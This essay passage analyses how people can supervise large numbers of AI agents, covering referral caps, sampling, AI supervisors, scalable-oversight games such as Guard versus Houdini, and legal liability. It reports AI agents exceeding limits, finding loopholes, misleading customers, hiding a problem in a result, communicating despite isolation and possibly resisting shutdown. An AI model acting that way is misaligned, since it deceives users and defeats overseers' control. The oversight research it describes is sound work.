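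The work needed to keep the map up to date depends on the size of the area and how fast it changes, not on the number of drones. In the Lieber Institute article, a Ukrainian commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Along 100 kilometres of front, that is 5,000 square kilometres. If officers divided it into one-kilometre squares and spent two minutes reviewing each square every six hours, the work would require about 28 people on duty around the clock. The same 28 people could set the limits for 100 drones or a million. With squares two kilometres wide, seven people would be enough, but each square would cover a more varied mix of places.

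Carey accepts that the hard part is keeping such a map accurate as the battle moves. He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome maps drafted by machines as long as people make the final decision. But an officer who approves thousands of machine-classified cells might be in the same position as Wood's officer who approves machine-selected targets.

### When something unexpected happens

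Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and no conversation beforehand covers every possibility. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. She thinks directives might work better for machines, because people can restrict a machine to a few functions. But when a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted, while a drone out of contact has nobody to do this.

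Limits can fail even when a machine stays within them. If farmers started ploughing at night to avoid daytime drone attacks, Wood's anti-tank weapon might attack their tractors while keeping to its permitted hours.

An agent may also find a way round a limit while pursuing its goal. If the hospital administrator forbids her agents to cancel cancer scans without asking, an agent that needs a slot might postpone a scan by three months instead. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent running an online business could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved companies while misleading customers about prices. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that if an AI system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. Agents may therefore find gaps in the rules more often than they would by chance.

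The damage depends partly on what agents do when no rule applies. If the administrator lists only what agents must not do, they can do anything she forgot to mention, whereas a list of what they may do blocks anything she left out. A list that allowed agents to move scans by up to three days would have prevented the three-month delay. It would also stop an agent from moving a scan by four days at the patient's request, unless the agent could ask somebody first. Strict limits therefore tend to produce more referrals.

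### When an agent breaks its limits

A limit that is only an instruction works only if the agent follows it. Devitt assumes that an autonomous system can't deviate from the actions its directive authorises. This may be true of a simple machine, but it wasn't true of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A limit is safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A purchasing agent that can use only an account containing £1,000 can't spend £2,000, whatever it decides to do. External barriers can also fail, as OpenAI discovered when agents it had meant to isolate found a way to communicate.

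Blycha and colleagues propose applying the limits through software that runs outside the agent, which they call a *legal interlock*. An agent created by another agent could never have more authority than its creator, and if the responsible person withdrew an agent's authority, every agent below it would lose theirs. The system couldn't stop someone from running a copy of an agent outside it, on their own computers. Organisations that use the system could only refuse to deal with that copy.

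They also argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable. If they are right, a manager whose only safeguard is a written instruction can't excuse herself by saying the agent ignored it.

### A thousand referrals an hour

If 1,000 agents each refer one decision an hour to a human, and each decision takes two minutes, the referrals create 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 33 people busy without a break. One person could answer 30 referrals an hour, or 3 per cent of them. After an eight-hour day, 7,760 referrals would still be waiting.

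Keeping everyone busy less than 70 per cent of the time would take 48 people. Operators in earlier studies performed worse above that level. One person working without breaks could cope only if each agent referred a decision no more than about once every 33 hours.

Escalation is more practical for an organisation than for one person. If 10 million agents each made one referral an hour, they would keep about 333,000 people busy. That is about a seventh of the 2.4 million supervisors in the human army described earlier.

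Someone also has to decide what happens to a referral that nobody answers. If the agents wait, 970 decisions an hour pile up and the hospital's scheduling stalls. If they go ahead after a time limit, most referrals only produce a record that the agent asked. If they drop the action, some patients won't get changes they need.

Even with enough staff, people see only the decisions that agents refer. Suppose the agents make 100,000 decisions in an hour, of which 100 are harmful, and refer 1,000, including 60 of the harmful ones. One person who answers 30 referrals chosen at random will see about two harmful decisions. If software could put the most dangerous referrals first, she might see as many as 30, and a full staff would see all 60. Nobody would see the other 40, because the agents didn't refer them. The agent that used one fly to represent a whole group made this kind of mistake when it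 submitted its result without reporting a problem.

### A cap on referrals

Blycha and colleagues would have an interlock, rather than the agent, decide which acts to refer to a person. The interlock allows an act, refuses it, refers it to a person or passes it to a central system that has more information. The agent can't suppress a referral. If the person approves, the software carries out exactly the act she saw and nothing else.

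They would also cap the rate of referrals, both for each agent and for all the agents together. If the administrator can properly judge 20 referrals an hour, her 1,000 agents would share a cap of 20 an hour, even if they created another 1,000 agents. If referrals exceeded the cap, the software would narrow what the agents were allowed to do, or stop them from creating more agents, until she had reviewed the backlog. An agent couldn't approve a referral from an agent it had created.

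The cap on referrals is attractive mainly because it limits the agents' work to what people have time to review. At the software company that doubled its output, a growing share of changes received no human review. A cap would have forced the company to hire more reviewers, write clearer rules or let the agents do less.

Narrowing the agents' authority shortens the queue only if the software refuses the acts they may no longer perform. If it refers those acts to the administrator instead, the queue gets longer. But refusing them can do harm, since a patient may need one of the changes. A few faulty agents could also use up the shared cap with pointless referrals, which is a good reason to cap each agent separately as well.

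The cap gives the administrator time to think, but she can still approve a referral without considering it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this, although it records who gave the approval. They also expect software to learn from a person's past answers and suggest new rules for the kinds of act she always approves. If she had been approving them without reading, a new rule could permanently allow kinds of act she never considered.

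The architecture is still a proposal. Its creators are testing it in simulations on a supercomputer but have no results to report. They call their claims that it would prevent certain failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification.

They also have a commercial interest in it, which they disclose in the paper. Most of them work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture, and three also work for LexChip, which has filed a related application. The paper urges governments to set up registries of AI agents and urges organisations to refuse unregistered agents, which could create a market for their inventions. The arithmetic behind the cap doesn't depend on who proposed it, but their belief that the whole system would reduce harm needs independent testing.

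### Checking a random sample

Instead of waiting for referrals, the administrator could check a random sample of the agents' actions. Suppose she checks 3,000 and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of finding no faults in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). After checking 3,000 actions without finding a fault, she can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

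A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 faults in a million actions. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the sample can't show that.

Sampling works well with large numbers of agents because the sample doesn't have to grow with them. If the administrator checks 3,000 actions and finds no faults, they can conclude with the same confidence that the fault rate is below one in a thousand, whether the agents performed a million actions or a billion. At two minutes per action, the check takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. But one fault per thousand actions is a million faults in a billion actions, so an organisation that runs more agents may need a lower rate and therefore a larger sample. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the administrator would have to check three million actions without finding a fault, which would take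 about 50 years of full-time work.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. If she noticed only that share of faults and found none in a sample of 3,000 actions, the true fault rate could still be about 0.7 per cent, or more than 7,000 faults in a million actions. Planting known faults in the sample would test whether she notices a larger share.

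A sample of all actions may also include very few of the ones that matter most. Suppose one change in 100 affects an urgent scan. A random sample of 3,000 changes will include about 30 that do. If none of the 30 has a fault, the rule of three shows only that the fault rate for changes to urgent scans is below about 10 per cent. It would make more sense to sample these changes separately, or to check them all if there are few enough.

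Sampling can also find mistakes that the agents failed to refer. In the example with 100,000 decisions an hour, 40 of the 99,000 that nobody saw were harmful, or about one in 2,500. A person checking those decisions at random would need a little over 80 hours, on average, to find the first harmful one, but she might then be able to write a rule that catches the others.

### Copies that fail together

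A clean sample is good evidence about the period it came from, but how well it predicts the next month depends on whether faults occur independently. A thousand human clerks make different mistakes at different times, so their total changes little from month to month. But copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake when they receive the same unfamiliar form or misleading message, so their total could rise suddenly.

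Suppose the administrator checks 100 actions a day for 30 days, and the long-run fault rate is one in 1,000. If the faults are scattered at random, the chance that all 3,000 actions will be correct is only about 5 per cent. If instead every agent works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a shared fault makes every action wrong, the long-run rate is the same, but the chance of finding no faults in the month is 97 per cent.

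For faults of the second kind, she has sampled 30 days rather than 3,000 actions. By the rule of three, 30 clean days show only that days with such faults make up less than about a tenth of the total. Checking more actions each day wouldn't help. She would learn more by testing the agents under conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a computer failure at another hospital or a sudden flood of emergency patients.

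Safeguards can also fail together. If three checks each miss one bad action in ten and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If a shared weakness makes them always miss the same actions, together they will still miss one in ten. Blycha and colleagues recognise this problem and propose spreading their safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

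An organisation could likewise run its agents on several models, or update a few agents before the rest. Using several models makes it less likely that all the agents will fail at once, but the person in charge then has more kinds of behaviour to understand.

### A policy and a single act

Sampling gives the administrator knowledge of how her policy of letting agents change appointments works in practice. If she has checked 3,000 changes, she can estimate how often the agents go wrong and explain why she thinks the benefits justify that risk. She can stop or restrict the agents if the error rate is too high. If she keeps them running, she is responsible for that choice and for the rate of harm she has accepted.

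She learns much less from the sample about a particular patient's cancelled scan. If she checks 3,000 changes out of a million, the chance that his is among them is 0.3 per cent. Even if it is, she will probably see it only after the agent has cancelled the scan. Sampling therefore gives her almost no chance to prevent the cancellation, and it doesn't explain why the agent chose him.

If the sample does include a wrongly cancelled scan, that one fault in 3,000 suggests about 330 in the million, though the true number could be much higher or lower. She now knows what to look for, and software can search the log for every other cancelled cancer scan. If she doesn't order that search, she can be to blame for what happens to those patients, even though she has never seen their names.

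## AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Software can review a million changes to appointments, which is too many for the hospital administrator. She could put one AI system in charge of every hundred agents, to check their work and stop harmful changes, and then supervise ten of these systems instead of 1,000 agents. A larger organisation could add layers, as an army does. If each AI supervisor could oversee 1,000 AI systems, 10 million agents would need 10,000 supervisors, and those would need another ten, which would be the only ones the person at the top dealt with directly.

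If AI systems can supervise other AI systems effectively, this refutes premise 4 of the five-step argument, because they can provide an army's layers of supervision without its 2.4 million human supervisors. Simple versions are already in use. At the software company that doubled its output, AI systems reviewed about 84 per cent of code changes, and Anthropic uses an automated check to decide which commands Claude Code may run. More elaborate methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

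### Passing a task down a chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for how authority and accountability should pass from one agent to another. Suppose the administrator asks a planning agent to rearrange next week's appointments. The planner delegates the scan appointments to a supervising agent, which delegates the individual changes to a scheduling agent.

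As in the legal interlock that Blycha and colleagues propose, an agent can't pass on more authority than it has, and software can withdraw authority from a whole chain of agents at once. A scheduling agent receives only the permissions its task needs, such as moving routine scans within a week, and separate rules limit which of those permissions it can pass on.

An agent should delegate a task only if the result can be checked. If it can't, the agent should split the task into smaller pieces until each one can be. Software can't easily check whether a week of scans has been scheduled fairly, but it can check that a scan moved by no more than three days and displaced no urgent patient. However, every piece can pass its check while the overall result is wrong, as when 40 purchasing agents each placed a reasonable order for the same part.

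The supervisor, not the planner, checks the scheduler's work and sends up a signed report, which in the paper's example contains a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The planner monitors how well the supervisor does this, perhaps with help from an outside body that certifies supervisors. The administrator can learn very little about a cancelled cancer scan from a score of 0.87, so she depends on the supervisor to have noticed that the scan mattered.

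The supervisor is accountable to the planner for all the work it accepted, including work it passed to the scheduler, even if the scheduler is at fault. But Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a person can't reasonably audit an agent many steps down the chain, and that a long chain may leave nobody who can answer for the result. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority.

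An AI system cannot bear liability itself because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, nobody can sanction it or hold it answerable. An agent could post a deposit and lose it for bad work, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, but the money would belong to a person or a company. A firebreak where the agent accepts liability might therefore settle who pays without settling who is to blame. If the agent instead stops to ask the human, a responsible person is back in the chain, but referrals queue up again.

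Long chains also spread misunderstandings. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that subordinates carry out without thinking. An AI agent will generally carry out any request that doesn't break a safety rule, so a poorly worded instruction can pass through five agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an instruction, or ask a person about it, when it is permitted but ambiguous in context. They want agents to ask mainly about important or uncertain cases, because too many questions would tire the person.

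The framework treats it as essential to find out how many agents one expert can watch before getting tired or missing too many mistakes. It gives no number. According to the framework, the number depends on the goal, the field, the difficulty of the work and how much reliability matters compared with cost. Simon said much the same about human managers in 1946. A central agent that coordinates others also has a span of control, limited by its computing power and by delays. The framework is a design rather than an experiment, so it can't show whether a person at the top of a chain of agents would understand what was happening at the bottom.

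### Weaker systems that oversee stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. In 2016, Amodei helped define it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. A later definition, which *Comprehension Audits* also quotes, concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

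Lacking the time to check work is a different problem from lacking the ability to judge it. The administrator could judge any one of her agents' changes but has no time to judge them all, while she might be unable to judge a new mathematical proof however much time she had. AI supervisors help with the first problem because they read quickly. The second is harder for them to solve, because a supervisor as capable as the agents it checks may be no more trustworthy than they are. Researchers have therefore asked whether a weaker system that people trust can oversee a stronger one that they don't.

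Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a system trying to defeat oversight, which they call Houdini. They had language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

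1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when the model could play no better. The slope of the rising part shows how much greater general ability helps each side.

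| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against a system 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

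A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing at random, so Debate's large lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks. In all four games, the estimated success rate falls further as the gap in ability grows.

The benefit of greater ability differed between games. In Debate and Wargames, more able models were better overseers but hardly better at defeating oversight. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because ability helped the saboteur more than the reviewer. More able saboteurs did better only because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Once they had, reviewers were no more likely to miss it.

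The percentages in the table are extrapolations that assume the straight lines continue beyond the models tested. The least and most able models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest saboteurs did not win much more than half the time against the weakest reviewers.

The games are also simpler than real supervision. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. No game had one overseer watching 1,000 agents, so the study measures the effect of a gap in ability, not of the number of agents.

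### When several steps help

A trusted system could oversee a slightly more able one, which would then become the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it oversees, but it also creates more opportunities to fail.

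Suppose the strongest system is 800 points more able than the one people trust. Suppose also that the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Their formula then gives these results:

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
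| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but oversight still fails two times out of three. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best, with a success rate of 1 per cent. In the games studied, more steps helped as the gap in ability widened in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for medium gaps and one was best for large gaps.

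The multiplication is the same as in Williamson's model of lost control, although these steps are successive generations of AI systems rather than ranks in one organisation. It assumes that steps fail independently. If a flawed overseer approves a flawed successor, later steps could be much less reliable than the formula suggests.

A small risk of irreversible failure accumulates with repeated use. If an organisation relies on AI systems to supervise other AI systems once a day, and each use carries a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control, it has about a 50 per cent chance of having lost control after 69 days.

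### Critics and panels

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge whether stronger models had solved programming problems and logic puzzles correctly. In one version, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In another, a critic also examined the answer and said whether it agreed. They tested five pairings of judge and stronger model.

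The critic helped in three of the pairings. The judges' scores for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critics' claims. In the two pairings where critics didn't help, the judges checked answers much less often once a critic had given an opinion, which resembles automation bias in people.

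Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. All the tasks also had answers that a computer could verify, which is often not true of agents' everyday work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it is too early to rank methods of scalable oversight for agents in real use.

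Organisations can also ask several AI systems to vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, when fewer than one such item would have been expected if the judges had made mistakes independently.

The paper converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

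*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the formula never gives more than 2.6 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different instructions, did not remove the shared errors. This weakens the advice to run agents and their supervisors on different models. Variety may still help, but an organisation can't assume that two models from different companies fail independently.

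### Two supervisors for the same agents

Suppose the administrator's agents make a million changes a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and an AI supervisor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, leaving 100. A second supervisor that also catches 90 per cent, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would reduce that to ten. If the second supervisor misses exactly the same faults as the first, it will catch none of the remaining 100.

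Real supervisors probably fall in between. If their misses were correlated at 0.39, as the nine judges' errors were, about 45 harmful changes would get through. That is less than half as many as with one supervisor, but more than four times as many as the administrator would expect if she assumed the misses were independent.

She can tell these cases apart by planting faults and counting how many of the first supervisor's misses the second one catches. If she plants 1,000, the first should miss about 100. If the second catches about 90 of those, their failures on this kind of fault are close to independent. How often the supervisors agree to approve a change doesn't distinguish the cases, because they agree on nearly everything in all of them.

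False alarms limit how the administrator can use the results. If the first supervisor also flags one in every 100 harmless changes, it will flag nearly 10,000 of them a month along with the 900 harmful ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take her about 363 hours a month, more than twice what one person can work. Only about one flagged change in 12 will be harmful, so she may also become less attentive. Adding an independent second supervisor with the same error rates would catch 90 more harmful changes but produce almost 9,900 more false alarms. She could let the software refuse every flagged change instead, but then thousands of patients wouldn't get changes they needed.

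### Responsible for the supervisors

AI supervisors can reduce harm without restoring human responsibility. If a hospital buys two AI supervisors and harmful changes fall from 1,000 a month to ten, its patients are far safer. But an administrator who never tested the supervisors couldn't explain why harm had fallen or say whether it would stay low. An administrator at another hospital might have only one supervisor, find through careful tests that it misses one harmful change in ten, and decide to accept that. Her patients would suffer more harm than those at the first hospital, but she would have much more of the knowledge and influence that responsibility requires.

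The case that AI supervision can restore responsibility rests on the administrator, who answers for choosing the supervisors, testing them and deciding what they may approve, much as a general answers for his choice of officers. She can test her supervisors more thoroughly than a general could test a colonel. Overnight, she could run a supervisor on 10,000 old bookings with 500 planted faults, and she could repeat the test after every update. If all her supervisors are copies of one system, she learns something about each of them by testing one.

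One objection to AI supervisors is that they only move the problem up one level. For example, an administrator who couldn't watch 1,000 agents also can't watch the decisions of ten AI supervisors that each handle 100,000 changes a month. Most of what she knows about the agents comes from the supervisors' reports. She could use another AI system to check the supervisors, but then she would need a reason to trust that system.

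Direct checks by a person can answer this objection, but adding layers can't. If the administrator judges some of the agents' changes herself, including ones the supervisors approved, she has evidence that doesn't depend on the supervisors' judgment. But random sampling becomes less useful for this as the supervisors improve. With 100 harmful changes left in a million, a sample of 3,000 will usually contain none, so it can't show whether 100 or ten remain. Planted faults can show the difference, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. In the biology laboratory, planting a more obvious mistake wouldn't have helped anyone catch the agent that used one fly to represent the group.

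These layers also differ from an army's because a sergeant can share the blame for what his soldiers do, but an AI supervisor can't. All the responsibility therefore has to rest with the people who chose, built or tested it. This may make the administrator more responsible than a manager who can share the blame with human deputies. It could also leave her in a moral crumple zone if the hospital gave her AI supervisors that she had no power to test or replace. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

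The patient whose scan was cancelled might get a better explanation, because the AI supervisor can record why it approved the cancellation. But a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its decision, as Tomašev and colleagues also note. The administrator can offer the record as evidence, but she shouldn't assume it gives the real reason for the decision.

All of this assumes that the administrator can recognise a bad decision. That is reasonable for appointments, but much less so for work that is beyond her, where she can neither judge a sample nor design a convincing fault. Experiments on weaker overseers are also least encouraging for that kind of work. Even with appointments, she may lose the skill if machines handle all the routine cases for years. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that agents could do, so that they stay able to judge it.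 Rearranging 30 appointments a week by hand would take the administrator about an hour.

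## Legal liability without direct supervision

A court can order a company to pay for harm that none of its staff foresaw. So one reply to the argument about span of control is that whether one person can supervise thousands of agents hardly matters, because the law can hold somebody liable anyway. The strength of this reply depends on which legal rule applies and who has to pay.

Suppose a property company runs 5,000 AI agents, each controlling the heating in one flat, and puts a single employee in charge of them all. On a freezing night, an agent turns off the heating in an empty flat to save energy. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins £40,000 of stock in the bookshop downstairs. The bookseller has no contract with the company, so she has to rely on the general rules about harm to strangers.

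### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the bookseller has to show that someone who owed her a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a foreseeable kind of damage. A mistake by the agent isn't enough to prove negligence.

A company can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what a particular agent would do. Blycha and colleagues explain that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but the precise way it happens does not, so they treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. A court then weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm.

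If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a flood in a winter, the company should expect five floods, costing £200,000. If a software rule that keeps every flat above 5°C costs £10,000 and would prevent nearly all the floods, the company was probably negligent to leave it out. A company with only ten agents would expect £400 of damage a winter, and might reasonably decide the rule wasn't worth its price. Leaving out a precaution with a fixed cost therefore becomes harder to justify as the number of agents grows.

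Hiring more supervisors is different because the cost rises with each one. Nine more employees at £50,000 each would cost £450,000 a year, more than twice the damage from all the floods. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and they would give more weight to a risk to life, but a court would probably not find the company negligent just because it gave one employee 5,000 agents and didn't hire nine more people.

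Even if the company should have hired more supervisors, the bookseller might not be able to prove that this would have saved her stock. Civil courts normally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the damage. In the earlier example of an overstretched supervisor, proper supervision would have prevented 45 of every 95 floods, about 47 per cent. If a court applied the usual test strictly, all 95 victims would lose, although poor supervision caused 45 of the floods. The bookseller would do better to base her claim on the lack of a temperature rule, because such a rule would almost certainly have protected her shop.

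### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. For example, if an employee sees a frost warning for a flat and ignores it, she is negligent and her employer has to pay.

If she missed the warning because 300 other warnings arrived that night, she may have done nothing wrong, and then the company has no wrong of hers to answer for. The agent's conduct doesn't help the bookseller, because the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can commit a wrong. Command responsibility has the same difficulty with drones.

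In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, looks for guidance in the American law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. He warns that applying it naively could make things worse, because liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control one has over the agent, and companies could avoid liability by failing to control their AI. A company with 5,000 agents per employee might then have a better defence than one with 50.

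Kolt thinks another rule from the same body of law is a more useful model. It makes people liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He also cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. On that principle, a court could ask whether a careful human caretaker would have turned off the heating during a frost. A careful caretaker probably wouldn't have, so the company would be liable no matter how many agents it had.

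In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were careless. Many countries apply it to the keepers of dangerous animals and the makers of defective products. If it applied to companies that use AI agents, the bookseller would only have to show that the company's agent caused the flood.

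Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide how many agents one person can supervise, because the company would have a financial reason to work this out itself. If a second employee costs £50,000 and prevents £70,000 of damage, the company saves money by hiring one. If a third would prevent only another £30,000, it stops at two. But if a £10,000 software rule would prevent nearly all the damage, the company will buy that instead and might then put 10,000 agents under one employee. Strict liability therefore encourages a company to limit the number of agents per person only when that is a cheap way to prevent harm.

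The case for strict liability is stronger if agents often do harm that nobody could foresee. Kolt doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for companies that deploy agents a "live legal question", but worry that companies couldn't manage or insure the risk without better technical and legal systems.

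Insurance matters partly because copies of an agent can fail together. If a faulty update turned off the heating in 1,000 flats on the same night, and each flat suffered £40,000 of damage, the total would be £40 million. An uninsured company with £2 million in assets would go bankrupt, and most of its victims would get very little. The company would also have had little financial reason to prevent losses beyond the £2 million it could lose. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might set their own limits on how many agents one employee could supervise.

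American states have begun to test these rules against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns ChatGPT rather than large numbers of agents.

### Why penalties don't deter an agent

Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability put pressure on people and companies. Kolt explains why the methods employers and courts use to influence human agents may fail with AI agents.

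Employers offer rewards such as bonuses, but money may not motivate an AI agent. A developer could build an agent that valued money, but its financial interests might then conflict with its user's, which is the problem bonuses are supposed to solve. Kolt also thinks that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than bad motives. The heating agent, for example, failed because it didn't account for the damage frost does to pipes.

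Monitoring becomes expensive when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. A company could use other AI agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways, and Kolt warns that people may trust the monitored agents more because the monitors are there. Monitoring only finds problems, so somebody still has to act on them.

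Enforcement normally means dismissal, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. These don't deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or other people's opinion. Its owner can switch it off, but this may be costly if the business depends on it, and Kolt notes that some agents may be able to resist.

These are good reasons to doubt that the threat of punishment will deter an agent, but people can still correct one. If the property company learns why the heating went off, it can change all 5,000 agents in an afternoon, much faster than it could retrain 5,000 caretakers. The law therefore has to give the company a reason to find and fix the fault. Kolt recommends giving agents identifiers and keeping logs of what they do, which would also help the bookseller prove which agent caused the flood.

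### Laws that put a human in the loop

Legislators can require a person to oversee the system beforehand, instead of deciding who pays after an accident. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that more than forty government policies already require human involvement in decisions by algorithms. They argue that regulators often add a human to make up for something a machine does badly, without considering the new problems that arise when the two work together. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

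Such laws often fail to specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues list many possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for decisions, slowing the process down, being accountable, and even providing a "warm body".

The right number of agents per person depends on the person's role. If the heating company's employee is supposed to correct errors, she needs few enough agents that she can check their settings. If she only takes over in emergencies, 5,000 might be manageable with good alarms and a reliable way to turn the heating back on. If her role is to be accountable, the company may need only her name. When a law requires "human oversight" without specifying which of these roles it means, the company can't tell from the law when it has given her too many agents.

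American legislators continue to propose human-in-the-loop requirements. The Social Science Research Council reports that sector-specific bills with these provisions have become a significant trend, and that unions see them as vital protection against job losses. Such a law could protect jobs even if the workers never caught a mistake.

Ben Green, who identified the forty-odd policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by making them look safe. An agency can answer complaints about a bad system by pointing to the official who reviews the system's decisions. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. Under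 a similar rule, the heating company would have to test whether its employee could spot a dangerous setting among 5,000 flats before relying on her to do so.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to design rules for the whole system of people and machines, and they point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this successfully. They take no side on whether a person or a machine should make a given decision.

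### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known oversight requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not protect them, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent the bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

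Article 14 doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. It specifies a number of people only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For all other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This text would support a regulator's argument that someone with 5,000 high-risk agents can't watch them all for malfunctions, but it would also support the company's reply that automatic alarms and a single stop button are proportionate.

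The requirement also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so it probably wouldn't cover the heating agents. *Regulating AI Agents*, which Kolt co-wrote, points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. It also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people.

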